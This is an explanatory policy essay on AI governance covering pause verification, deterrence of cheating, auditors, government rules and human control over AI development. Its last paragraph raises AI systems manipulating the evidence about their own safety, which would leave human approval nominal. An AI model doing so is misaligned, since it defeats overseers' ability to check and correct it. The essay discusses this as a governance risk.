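Inspectors have to catch at least 75% of cheats if the lead is worth three times as much as the penalty, but 25% is enough if the penalty is three times as large as the value of the lead. Recursive self-improvement makes cheating harder to deter because a company might expect the value of the lead, $G$, to be enormous, since a lead of a few months could keep growing. The company might also expect to be too powerful to punish by the time anyone found out.

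A pause needs rules for what starts it, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic thinks this is all possible in principle, but notes that earlier verification systems took decades to build. A single company could pause at once, though Anthropic expects this would mostly change who leads. This is the most serious objection to acting alone, and it is strongest when the next company is close behind and less careful. It is weaker for a company with a clear lead, which could take some time for safety work and still be ahead. Anthropic accepts this in the first of its policy's two promises to delay.

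### What governments could require

GovAI notes that company policies like these have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic thinks the best way to apply its recommendations to the whole industry is probably to let third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. If countries do this by law, Anthropic wants them to agree on standards of evidence to avoid a race to the bottom.

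Outside auditors could fix one of the main weaknesses of the companies' policies, which is that each company judges its own compliance. How much they achieve would depend on what they can see and publish. Anthropic removed evidence from METR's October assessment, which shows that a company can limit what an auditor publishes.

President Trump has generally opposed strict regulation of AI, partly out of concern that it would let China overtake the United States. This is the companies' argument about careless rivals applied to countries, and it has the same weakness. The risk of falling behind China is a good reason for the United States not to stop alone, but it is also a reason to seek an agreement that both countries can verify.

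Compulsory rules might leave fewer companies in control of the most powerful systems. If every developer had to spend as much on monitoring as OpenAI does, large companies could afford this more easily than small ones. Anthropic suggests sparing smaller developers from unnecessary burdens. But an exemption based on size would work only while small developers could not build dangerous models, and that becomes less certain every year as training gets cheaper and more efficient.

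Any requirement that people stay in control would also need a practical test of whether they do. A company could technically comply by having a person approve every training run, even if AI had designed the run, written the code and prepared the safety evidence. Anthropic recommends that developers consider, at its research threshold, whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence about their own safety. The requirement would therefore have to cover whether the person giving approval has the ability and time to check that evidence independently.
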